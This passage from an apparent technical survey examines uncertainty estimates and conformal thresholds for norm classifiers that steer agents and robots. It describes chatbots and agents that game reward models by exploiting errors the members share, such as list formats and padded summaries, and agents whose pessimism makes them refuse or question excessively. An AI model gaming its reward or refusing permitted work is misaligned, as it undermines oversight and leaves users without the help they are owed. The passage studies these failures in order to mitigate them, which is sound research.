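No one seems to have published a test of an ensemble of norm models inside an acting agent; searches of machine-learning preprints found none. The closest work is by Mujtaba and colleagues, whose agent averages the outputs of several classifiers. But each classifier covers a different attribute, such as killing or stealing, so a difference between two of them doesn't suggest that either is wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act under several moral theories at once, which is a different problem from uncertainty about a model's predictions.

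The evidence on ensembles therefore comes mostly from reward models for chatbots. A chatbot optimized for a reward model's score will find responses that the model wrongly scores highly. Its responses improve up to a point, after which their quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Similarly, an agent that learns to play with a norm model's penalty in place could learn which profitable violations go unflagged.

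Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether pessimistic scores prevent this. To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as their standard of true quality. They had this "gold" model choose between pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on those choices, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five differed only in their random seeds. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

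They optimized against the small models in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers took n up to 12,500, which gives many chances for a response that the reward model scores too highly. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself.

In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and spread-penalized scores showed no overoptimization in either condition. Using the mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates a response can give it a high average.

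Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic scores alone reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without notably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

The variance among the members' scores helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the chatbot optimized the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times when the score included a penalty for variance. So optimizing the mean moves the chatbot toward responses on which the members disagree, and the penalty largely prevents that.

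Coste and colleagues also found that four or five members did better than three, with little difference between four and five. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and 0.5 was the best in best-of-n sampling. But their penalty uses the variance, the square of the standard deviation. On the two example actions, that penalty with λ = 0.5 would give A a score of .314 and B a score of .320, so the agent would still favor A. A value of λ from one formula or scale of scores therefore shouldn't be copied to another.

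These results are encouraging, but the setup favors ensembles. The noise consisted of random reversals, which leave no consistent pattern to learn, so models with different seeds can plausibly react to them differently. Human judgments also contain consistent biases, which all the members can learn.

### The members share mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and made the ensemble members more varied. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five had a different random seed, which set both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every model five times on each of three tasks: acting as a helpful chatbot, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news faithfully. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

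The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model had to pick the best of 16 new summaries, two models from the same pretraining run agreed only 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40%.

The comparison also shows that changing only the fine-tuning seed fails to reveal some errors, because models from the same pretraining run inherit them. The summaries that one model scored highest got higher scores from other models in its pretraining run than from models in different runs.

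Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the reward models' scores on a common scale before combining them. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses, so all of an ensemble member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. This makes the lowest of five members' scores meaningless. The researchers solved this with a training term that pulls the scores toward zero. Norm models trained on labels for individual actions don't have this problem, although a member with unusually extreme scores can still determine most of the worst-case scores.

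The following table gives results for ensembles with different pretraining runs. Each number is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original system. The chatbot generated 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each helpful answer.

| Rule | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Helpfulness, largest models |
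|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Worst case | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Because high rewards are good, a pessimistic reward subtracts the spread instead of adding it. All the ensembles beat a single model, but pessimism contributed little. It helped slightly with the smallest models and did slightly worse than the mean with the largest. Ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds gained less, and their mean reached 87.3% on summaries with the largest models.

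Coste and colleagues benefited more from pessimism, perhaps because their reward models were weaker, a quarter of their labels were wrong, and the chatbot searched through up to 12,500 candidates instead of 64. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered. For a norm model, the choice of λ may well matter less than how varied the ensemble's members are.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five tricks the chatbots had learned that the ensembles failed to prevent. About 50% of the chatbot's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of answers in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out more of the numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. In each case, the ensemble's members had all learned to reward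 the same feature.

They explain that an ensemble's members disagree mainly near the decision boundary, where a small difference between them changes the verdict. Far from the training data, the members may all extend the same pattern in the wrong direction. For example, if longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, every member can give a high score to one that is far too long.

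The main weakness of an ensemble of norm models is that models trained on the same judgments can agree on a wrong score, and a pessimistic score then offers no protection. If all five members give a harmful action a score of .05, the worst case is also .05, the standard deviation is 0, and no value of λ will make the agent cautious.

Suppose each member's error is c + dₘ, where c is common to all members, dₘ belongs to member m alone, and all the parts are independent. Averaging shrinks the individual part but leaves c unchanged, and the spread between members reflects only the individual part. If c accounts for 80% of the variance in each member's error, averaging five members reduces the typical error by about 8%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only about 11%. The spread will be about 45% (√0.2) of a single member's typical error, however many members there are. A larger λ could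 compensate if the shared part were the same proportion of the error everywhere, but it is likely to be largest on the actions that nobody thought to include in the training data.

Using different model families should help, though less than one might hope. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a paper on sorting network-security alerts, cites studies that found large language models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures differ. The paper describes this as a problem for systems that send a case to a human only when the models disagree, because nobody reviews a case if the models agree on a wrong answer.

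Models also share errors when they judge norms. The models in Russo and colleagues' study leaned toward "acceptable", but others lean toward excessive blame. *SocialGaze* (2024) tested language models on stories whose narrators had asked whether they were in the wrong. People blamed the narrator in 15.94% of cases. Models that answered without deliberating generally blamed the narrator more often than people did, and GPT-3.5, the largest of these models, did so in 50.77% of cases. Making it consider the situation first reduced this to 23.98%. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that all the open-source models it tested overestimated wrongness, while the closed-source models other than Claude were close to human ratings. An ensemble of open-source models could agree on a verdict that is too harsh, and a pessimistic rule would make it harsher. Adding a closed-source model might expose the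 error.

### Cheaper estimates from one model

An ensemble of five large models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model by measuring how unfamiliar an input is.

Just before the output layer, the model represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let e be the embedding of the new input and eᵢ that of training example i. The uncertainty is

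U = b · √(eᵀ K⁻¹ e), where K = κI + Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ

The matrix K summarizes which directions the training examples cover. I is the identity matrix, κ is a small positive constant that makes the inversion possible, and b is a constant that depends on the training data. U gets smaller as more training examples point in the same direction as e.

Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, 100 training examples are (1, 0), one is (0, 1), and κ and b are both 1. Then K has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new input (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√101, or about 0.10, and a new input (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A program can compute K⁻¹ once in advance, and each estimate then takes very little time.

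Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a larger gold model. During reinforcement learning, U rose as the reward model's scores moved away from the gold scores. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen for a similar total size, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. Using five such models didn't help.

They then subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during training, and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting chatbots. The single-model estimate beat the small ensemble in 64% of comparisons on summaries and lost in 26%. On general assistance it won 39.5% and lost 31%. This suggests that one good model can be a better use of a fixed amount of memory than three weaker ones. It doesn't prove that U measures uncertainty better than an ensemble does, because the larger reward model may simply have scored responses more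 accurately.

The same formula could work for a norm model, with descriptions of actions as inputs, though this too is untested inside an agent. Because it measures distance from the training data rather than disagreement, it could catch some of the cases where the ensemble's members agree on a wrong answer. But K doesn't include the labels of the training examples. If American crowdworkers judged eating with the left hand thousands of times and always found it acceptable, U will be low for a dinner in Delhi unless the embedding clearly reflects the location. The estimate also relies on the embedding to separate new kinds of action from familiar ones, and the theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

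### A pessimistic ensemble without a reward model

By 2026, researchers had extended pessimistic ensembles to direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one adapter on each. Apart from a correction for each member's scale, the combined chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it.

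Suppose three members choose between two responses. They give the first response probabilities of .6, .5 and .1, and the second .4, .5 and .9. The combined chatbot uses the lowest probability for each response, so a single member can make a response unlikely. Here the lowest values are .1 and .4, so after rescaling it chooses the first response 20% of the time and the second 80%. A simple average would give 40% and 60%.

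In the experiments, ordinary direct preference optimization improved the chatbots at first and then made them worse, while the ensemble method's results rose and stayed up. At its best, the ensemble method beat the original model in 76.1% of comparisons when that model was a Llama and 87.2% when it was a Mistral. The better of two rival pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

In the experiments, two or three members were enough, and in two of the models more members made the results worse because each had less data to learn from. In theory, the best choice is the smallest ensemble that still guarantees pessimism. That guarantee requires many more members than the experiments used, so the proof doesn't cover them, although they show that the method works in practice. Even for a single prompt with ten possible responses, 95% confidence requires 27 members under the formula.

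The sum of the lowest probabilities also measures how much the members agree. It is 1 if they agree completely, and .5 in the example. Barla and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a chatbot could answer "I do not know" when its members put too little probability on any common answer. An agent with a short list of actions could compute the sum directly and use a low value as a reason not to act on its own.

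### When caution becomes refusal

Every pessimistic method treats uncertainty about an action as if it were evidence of harm. This is reasonable when a mistake would be serious and a good alternative exists. But the classifier may be uncertain about an action only because it is unusual, and an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can become useless in a new setting.

We have good reason to distrust scores on unfamiliar material. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, separated chatbot responses whose word choices all occur in similar contexts in the reward model's training data from those with at least one word choice that doesn't. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of comparisons for familiar responses and 58.10% for unfamiliar ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

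Dai and colleagues object that ensembles and uncertainty penalties also distort the scores of familiar responses, which may keep a system from finding the best one. Their method leaves the scores of familiar responses unchanged and gives every unfamiliar response the lowest possible value. That suits a chatbot, which can nearly always find a familiar way to answer. But an agent in a new game may have no familiar actions, and the same rule would then give all its actions the lowest value.

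If a pessimistic score flags every action, an agent that can refuse will refuse them all and stop working. The Jiminy Cricket agent can't refuse, so such a score would leave it as free to do harm as an agent with no norm model.

An agent that attends only to avoiding violations becomes less useful even if its moral judgments are perfect. Mujtaba and colleagues included an oracle agent that used the true annotations to keep violations low. It earned 13.1 points, barely more than random play and less than half of what the unsteered agent earned. A designer therefore has to count the acceptable actions an agent gives up as well as the violations it avoids.

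One way to be less pessimistic is to apply the worst case to a whole plan instead of to each action. Suppose one member scores the two steps of a plan .1 and .6, and another scores them .6 and .1. Taking the worst score for each step gives a total of 1.2, although each member's total is .7. Zhang and colleagues use a related idea in their full method, which finds the single most pessimistic reward function that is still plausible and applies it to all responses together. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately. It also produced better summaries, winning 67% of comparisons and losing 30%, but some of the improvement may be due to high-quality reference summaries that the alternative didn't have.

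## Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

A norm score, pessimistic or not, still needs a cut-off. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.39 by allowing 10% false alarms on one collection of game commands, but this doesn't limit how many wrong actions pass. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit that error, which designers fear more. The designer chooses what share of wrong actions may pass, and a short calculation on labelled cases gives a cut-off that keeps to that share on average. This works with any score, but with a bad one the agent will reject many acceptable actions.

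### Deriving the cut-off

The designer collects n actions that people judged wrong and that played no part in training the norm model. The norm model scores them, and the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of wrong actions that may pass, let

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

The cut-off, or conformal threshold, is the k-th smallest score. The agent may take an action only if its score is below that.

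With 99 wrong actions and α = 0.05, k is 5, so the cut-off is the fifth smallest score. Suppose that is 0.12. Now a new wrong action arrives from the same source. Together with the 99 old ones it makes 100 wrong actions, and nothing marks the new one out, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the old fifth-smallest score only if it takes one of the five lowest places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. (Ties can only make this chance smaller.)

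The argument doesn't depend on how good the norm model is. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 actions is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn independently from one source. The designer also has to fix everything that goes into the score beforehand, including the number of ensemble members and the weight λ on their disagreement. If someone tries ten values of λ on the same 99 actions and keeps the most convenient cut-off, the old actions have influenced the score and the new one hasn't, so the 100 scores are no longer exchangeable.

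A strict error bound requires a lot of data. For α = 0.001, 99 wrong actions give k = 0.1, which rounds down to zero, so no cut-off qualifies and the agent has to block everything. The smallest n that gives k = 1 is 999. Even then, the cut-off is the lowest of the 999 scores, and one harmless action mislabelled as wrong could lower it to nearly zero.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 wrong actions the designer could have collected. For any particular set, the true share of wrong actions that pass follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With k = 5 and n = 99, that share exceeds 5% for about 45% of possible sets and exceeds 9% for about one set in twenty. A designer who calibrates once and then deploys the agent for a year would probably want a stronger guarantee. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) calibrate to a stricter rate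 than the one they promise, so that the promise holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With their 400 examples, they calibrate to about 11% in order to promise at most 15% failures. In the example with 99 wrong actions, using the second smallest score instead of the fifth would keep the share under 5% for about 96% of sets.

### What the 5% refers to

The guarantee limits the share of wrong actions that pass the cut-off. A designer's error budget is the share of autonomous actions taken that they will allow to be wrong. To convert one rate into the other, the designer needs to know how common wrong actions are before the cut-off is applied and how many acceptable ones it blocks.

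A threshold that lets few wrong commands through may also block many acceptable ones. The Jiminy Cricket norm model had an AUROC of 72.5%. If the scores of wrong and acceptable commands, suitably rescaled, formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that only 5% of wrong commands pass would block about 79% of the acceptable ones. Under the same assumption, the cut-off of 0.39 stopped only about a third of the wrong commands. The bell curves are a guess, but changing the cut-off can't make a weak classifier better at separating wrong commands from acceptable ones.

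Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate actions are wrong. On average, 1.5 wrong actions and about 206 acceptable ones pass, so fewer than 1% of the passing actions are wrong. If 30% of the candidates are wrong, an average of 15 wrong actions and about 148 acceptable ones pass, so about 9% of the passing actions are wrong. The conformal guarantee is 5% in both cases.

### Act, refuse or ask

A single cut-off only separates permitted actions from blocked ones, but adding a second lets the system ask a human about actions that score between the two cut-offs. To set the second cut-off, the designer scores actions that people judged acceptable and takes the k-th largest score. With 99 such actions and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, k is 10, and the cut-off might be 0.70.

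Each new action then gets a prediction set, a list of the labels that its score doesn't rule out. The set includes "wrong" if the score is at least 0.12, and "acceptable" if it is at most 0.70. An action that scores 0.05 gets {acceptable}, and the agent may take it. One that scores 0.90 gets {wrong}, and the agent refuses. Taking the lantern scores 0.50 and gets both labels, so the agent asks a human. Again on average, at most 5% of wrong actions get {acceptable}, and at most 10% of acceptable actions get {wrong}.

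With an excellent norm model, the cut-offs can cross. If nearly all wrong actions score above 0.60 and nearly all acceptable ones score below 0.30, a score of 0.45 rules out both labels. The action is unlike either group, so asking a human is sensible here too.

With a weak model, most actions score between the two thresholds. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an agent using the Jiminy Cricket model with these two error rates would act on about 21% of acceptable commands, refuse 10% and ask about the other 69%. The agent asks whenever the score rules out neither label, regardless of how much time or effort the question takes.

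### Errors of unequal severity

Counting every wrong action that passes as one error treats trespassing like killing. Conformal risk control replaces the count with a loss of any size up to some maximum B. Let λ now stand for the strictness of the agent, which acts only on scores below 1 − λ. For each calibration case i, the loss Lᵢ(λ) is the severity of the action if it passes at that strictness, and 0 if it doesn't. The designer picks the smallest λ for which

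(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B amounts to assuming that the new action is the worst possible one and that it passed. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If all the cases are wrong actions and each error counts as 1, this gives the same cut-off as before. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, four may pass, so the cut-off is the fifth smallest score.

The Jiminy Cricket degrees run from 1 for trespassing to 3 for killing, and acceptable actions have a loss of 0. If the designer calibrates on 999 candidate actions in their natural mixture and allows 0.01 points of harm per candidate, the harm that passes in the calibration set must add up to at most 0.01 × 1,000 − 3 = 7 points, which could be seven trespasses, or two killings and a trespass. Many people would say that a killing is more than three times as bad as a trespass. This kind of guarantee needs the most data for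 rare and terrible errors. If the designer makes a killing 100 times as bad as a trespass, B becomes 100, and the same α requires at least 9,999 cases instead of 299.

The method also assumes that greater strictness never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. An agent can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a permissive agent steals the lantern, for a loss of 2 points. A stricter agent leaves the lantern, walks on in the dark and knocks someone down a flight of stairs, killing them, for a loss of 3. The strictest agent stays where it is, for a loss of 0.

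One repair replaces each loss with the largest loss at that strictness or any greater one, so that 2, 3, 0 becomes 3, 3, 0. This restores the guarantee, but the agent may become much stricter than necessary unless the original losses were nearly monotone. A milder repair makes the same replacement in the average loss over all cases instead of in each case's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this gives a lower curve, but the designer loses the correction for finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. A monotone loss keeps the chosen threshold stable when one case is removed, and this stability gives the guarantee. A designer whose loss isn't monotone could therefore try to show stability directly.

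### A robot that asks when two plans survive

The best-known system that uses prediction sets to decide when to ask a question is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues built for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot's planner is a language model, PaLM-2L in the main experiments.

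The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. For calibration, Ren and colleagues labelled 400 scenarios with the correct option, which took about an hour and a half when each scenario had one decision and four hours when it had several. They recorded the probability the model gave the correct option in each scenario, and used the rule above to set the threshold near the low end of those probabilities.

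In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, one decision | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
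| Sorting food, several decisions | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |

The plans met the target in both tasks. Some correct plans still failed physically, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan and a robot can drop the bowl. Without help, the planner was right in 62% of the kitchen trials and 41% of the sorting trials.

To achieve this result, the sorting robot asked a question in nearly every trial and at 58% of all steps. KnowNo still asked less often than a simpler rule that adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With both tuned in simulation to the same success rate, KnowNo asked in 67% of kitchen trials and the simpler rule in 81%.

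Ren and colleagues also replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content. The guarantee still held, with the system choosing the right plan in 87% of cases, but it asked the person for help more often, in 86% of cases.

They also tried an ensemble made from 20 versions of the prompt. It did well at some settings, but in some scenarios none of the 20 versions led to the correct option. The estimated probability of that option was then zero, and asking a human more often stopped improving the results.

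### Better scores, fewer questions

Later work mostly keeps the calibration and improves the scores. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) gave the planner worked examples from 400 tasks. For each task, they told a language model which options were valid and had it explain why. In a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons about the options before scoring them. Correct options then tend to get higher probabilities, so calibration sets a higher threshold and fewer irrelevant options pass it.

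The following results are for GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, some with a safety hazard. "Needless questions" is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the planner asked a question. "Errors when not asking" is the share of its confident decisions that were wrong.

| Method | Target | Success | Asked | Needless questions | Errors when not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 85% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
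| Introspective, conformal | 85% | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, no guarantee | none | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column matters most to someone with an error budget. KnowNo met its guarantee, within sampling error, even though more than a third of the decisions it made alone were wrong. This was possible because it asked for help in 77.5% of the tasks, where a person could correct it. The guarantee covers the robot and its helper together, and gives little indication of how well the robot does when nobody checks.

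The version with no guarantee, in which GPT-4 reasons and then states the valid options, did best by a wide margin. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the conformal version aims for 85% and could have aimed higher, though it would then have asked more questions. But the version with no guarantee also listed exactly the valid options in 93% of tasks, against 58% for the conformal one, so a guarantee alone is a poor reason to prefer one system over another.

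*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner itself to produce small prediction sets, which reduced the need for help compared with its baselines.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) consults a second model before asking a person. The system translates instructions such as "never pick up crate 8" into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. It builds the formula piece by piece, asking GPT-4o for each piece ten times and scoring each answer by how often it appears. This works even when the developer doesn't reveal a model's probabilities. If several answers pass the threshold, DeepSeek v3 produces its own set, and the system keeps only the answers in both. If more than one remains, the system asks the user.

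To keep the guarantee, calibration uses the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct answer at any step. With a 99% target, the share of formulas that needed a person's help fell from 36.5% to 4%, and 99.24% of the translations were correct. This reduction may not carry over to norms, where two models might both favour "acceptable" and leave it as the only remaining answer. Calibration would catch a shared bias that appears in the labelled cases, but only by lowering the threshold and sending more cases to a person.

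In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) let the robot ask for a demonstration as well as act or ask for clarification. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes, and has a vision-language model judge which outcomes fit the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If it is the only option left, a clearer instruction wouldn't help, so the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement.

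When several options are acceptable, KnowNo is calibrated so that the set keeps at least one of them, while Yuan and colleagues calibrate theirs to keep all of them. The robot then can't settle on one reading of an ambiguous request without asking. In a task with a cup and two bins, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same robot without calibration. That is only three more successes in 20 trials, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

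### What carries over to norms

These experiments test whether a robot understood an instruction. None used a norm model, so their results on success and questions don't show what a norm classifier would achieve. The calculation still applies to a norm classifier because it needs only scores and labels. Bad scores would most likely also lead to extra questions instead of extra errors, as they do in these experiments.

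KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply well to norms because it assumes that the helper picks the correct option whenever it is on the list. That assumption is reasonable for the bowl, since the person who gave the instruction knows which bowl they meant. But when people disagree about a norm, as they do about reclining an airline seat, the list contains no correct option.

The labels in the calibration set have the same weakness. Under the guarantee, an action is wrong only if most annotators called it wrong. If five of nine annotators find reclining a plane seat acceptable, the agent can recline seats as often as it likes without any of those actions counting towards its 5% error limit. Sundarsingh and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when one of their instructions had two defensible readings. They declared one correct and counted the other as an error. They point out that the guarantee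 may fail if the eventual user reads such instructions differently from the person who labelled the calibration data. The mismatch would be more serious if American annotators labelled the data and the agent had to act at a dinner in Delhi.

If the designer leaves out cases on which annotators disagree, as ETHICS did, the calibration guarantee applies only to clear cases. With conformal risk control, the designer could instead keep those cases and use the share of annotators who object as the loss. This would limit the average share of people who object to what the agent does.

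Even if everyone accepts the labels, an agent can meet its average error target and still be wrong nearly every time on one group of cases. Suppose one wrong action in twenty concerns table manners outside the United States, and the norm model scores all of those near zero. The agent could take every one of those actions and stay within a 5% error limit. Liang and colleagues' data contain a similar pattern. On the mixed set of household tasks, 7% of KnowNo's option lists included something unsafe, compared with 64% on a set of only safety-critical tasks, where the success rate was still close to the target at 83%.

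A designer can calibrate separately for each group that matters, but must identify the groups beforehand, and at α = 0.05 each group needs at least 19 wrong actions of its own. The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of cases changes. Sundarsingh and colleagues aimed for 99% but got 84.5% on new kinds of task.

### When the agent picks from what passes

The guarantee applies to a wrong action drawn at random, but an agent generates many candidates, discards those above the cut-off and takes the most rewarding of the rest. This mismatch is the most serious problem for an agent, and it remains even if conditions don't change and everyone agrees on the labels.

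Suppose ten of the candidates at some step are wrong, and each passes independently with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If wrong actions earn more reward than the harmless options, as burglary does in some games, the agent will take any wrong action that passes the cut-off. With a 5% error rate and ten wrong actions available, this can lead to a violation at 40% of steps if each action passes or fails independently. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the ten always pass or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever pass at once. The guarantee still holds in the narrow sense that each wrong action has only a 5% chance of passing.

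The errors also add up over time. With three wrong candidates per step, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%, and over 100 independent steps at least one is practically certain to pass. If the agent also learns to exploit the norm model's mistakes, the wrong actions it proposes no longer resemble those in the calibration set, and they pass more often than those did.

The crudest fix is to divide α by the largest number of wrong candidates the agent might face. With ten wrong candidates and a 5% limit per step, each may pass with probability at most 0.005. The candidates need not be independent, but this limit requires at least 199 calibration cases of wrong actions, and the lower cut-off blocks more acceptable actions.

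Treating the whole decision as one case is usually better. The designer collects, for example, 99 situations in which at least one of the agent's own candidates was wrong, has people label every candidate, and records only the lowest score that any wrong candidate received in each situation. The cut-off is the fifth smallest of those 99 scores. In a new situation of the same kind, the chance that any wrong candidate passes is at most 5%, so the chance that the agent picks a wrong one is also at most 5%, however it chooses among those that pass. The drawback is the amount of labelling, since 99 situations with 20 candidates each need 1,980 labels.

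Ren and colleagues extend this idea to whole episodes. Steps within a task aren't exchangeable, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next, but complete tasks can be. They therefore represent each task by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step. The 75% target for food sorting in the table is a rate per task, which partly explains why the robot asked so often. For a norm agent, the matching number would be the lowest score of any wrong candidate in the episode, and α = 0.05 would require at least 19 fully labelled episodes.

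In KnowNo's calibration tasks, the robot always did the right thing at earlier steps. This matches deployment as long as the prediction sets contain the right option, because the robot, with help, then stays on the same path. When several options are acceptable, the robot could take a different path, so Ren and colleagues need the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, even if they would prefer another. This is harder for a norm agent, because most steps in a game or an errand have many acceptable actions, and changing the cut-off changes which one the agent takes. Its episodes may then differ from those used for calibration.

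The designer can respond by calibrating on the agent's own behavior. The agent runs with a provisional cut-off, people label the candidates it meets, and the designer computes a new cut-off from those episodes. The new cut-off changes the behavior again, so the designer has to repeat the process whenever anything important changes. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training, because the robot's movements no longer follow the distribution used in the previous calibration.

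Repetition alone doesn't prove that the last cut-off fits the behavior it produces. To check the fit, the designer can freeze the agent and the cut-off and run new episodes. If 59 independent episodes contain no violation, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such episodes would contain one. This check doesn't need conformal prediction, and it counts violations the agent actually committed rather than ones it might have committed.

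## Choosing an action when people disagree about the norm

Suppose a norm model predicts with high confidence that 45% of people would object to an action. Neither more data nor another person's opinion will settle whether the agent should take it. A conformal threshold doesn't help either, because calibrating it means treating every case as having a right answer. The designer therefore needs a way to recognise such cases and a separate rule for them.

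### A robot that sorts scenes by agreement

*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for household robots that does both. It learns from people's ratings of robot actions in simulated homes. In a dataset called MannersDB, about 15 people rated each of 750 scenes. They scored eight things the robot might do, such as vacuuming or serving warm food, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explained their ratings. A second dataset, MannersDB+, has 3,000 scenes, three robots and nine actions, but only about three ratings per scene.

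For each scene, the researchers computed the variance of people's ratings of every action. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the scenes into two groups based on these variances, and called the low-variance group "certain" and the other "uncertain". A robot in a new home has no such ratings, so the researchers trained classifiers to predict a scene's group from features such as how many people are present and whether music is playing.

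In scenes with low uncertainty, GRACE uses a language model's score for each action. In scenes with high uncertainty, it also uses a person's explanation, such as "there is a child next to the robot". A program turns the explanation into seven numbers for topics like safety, crowding and whether people are busy. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, combines these numbers with the language model's scores and outputs corrected scores.

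Predicting which scenes people disagree about was hard. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on scenes where people agree and the accuracy on scenes where they disagree. Guessing gives 50%. The best classifier reached 64% on MannersDB. On MannersDB+, logistic regression reached 56%, and the other classifiers did about as well. Human volunteers who guessed whether people would agree scored 50% and 45%.

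Noisy labels partly explain the low scores. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a variance computed from three ratings has a typical error as large as the true variance, compared with about 38% of it for 15 ratings. Doğan and colleagues also suspect that the number of ratings explains why the classifiers did better on MannersDB. Noisy labels would lower the volunteers' scores too, so their low scores don't prove that people can't recognize a controversy.

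A classifier with 56% accuracy isn't much use to a robot. Judging by how the errors average out, about a third of the MannersDB+ scenes are uncertain. If the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, in 300 scenes it would identify 56 of the 100 uncertain ones, miss 44, and make the robot ask for explanations in 88 scenes where people agree.

### People can agree while the model is wrong

When GRACE predicts that people agree with each other, it leaves the language model's score uncorrected. But "certain" refers only to agreement among people, so the model's score may still be far from their view.

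On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's root-mean-square error was 1.28 in certain scenes and 1.54 in uncertain ones. This looks like a reason to rely on it more in certain scenes. However, some error is unavoidable when people differ, since a single score can't match them all. From the average log variances that the paper reports, people's ratings had a variance of about 0.55 in certain scenes and 1.28 in uncertain ones. If we subtract these from GPT-4o's squared errors, about 1.09 remains in both groups. So GPT-4o seems to have been about one point away from the average opinion whether or not people agreed. (This is a rough estimate, which assumes natural logarithms and errors measured against individual ratings.)

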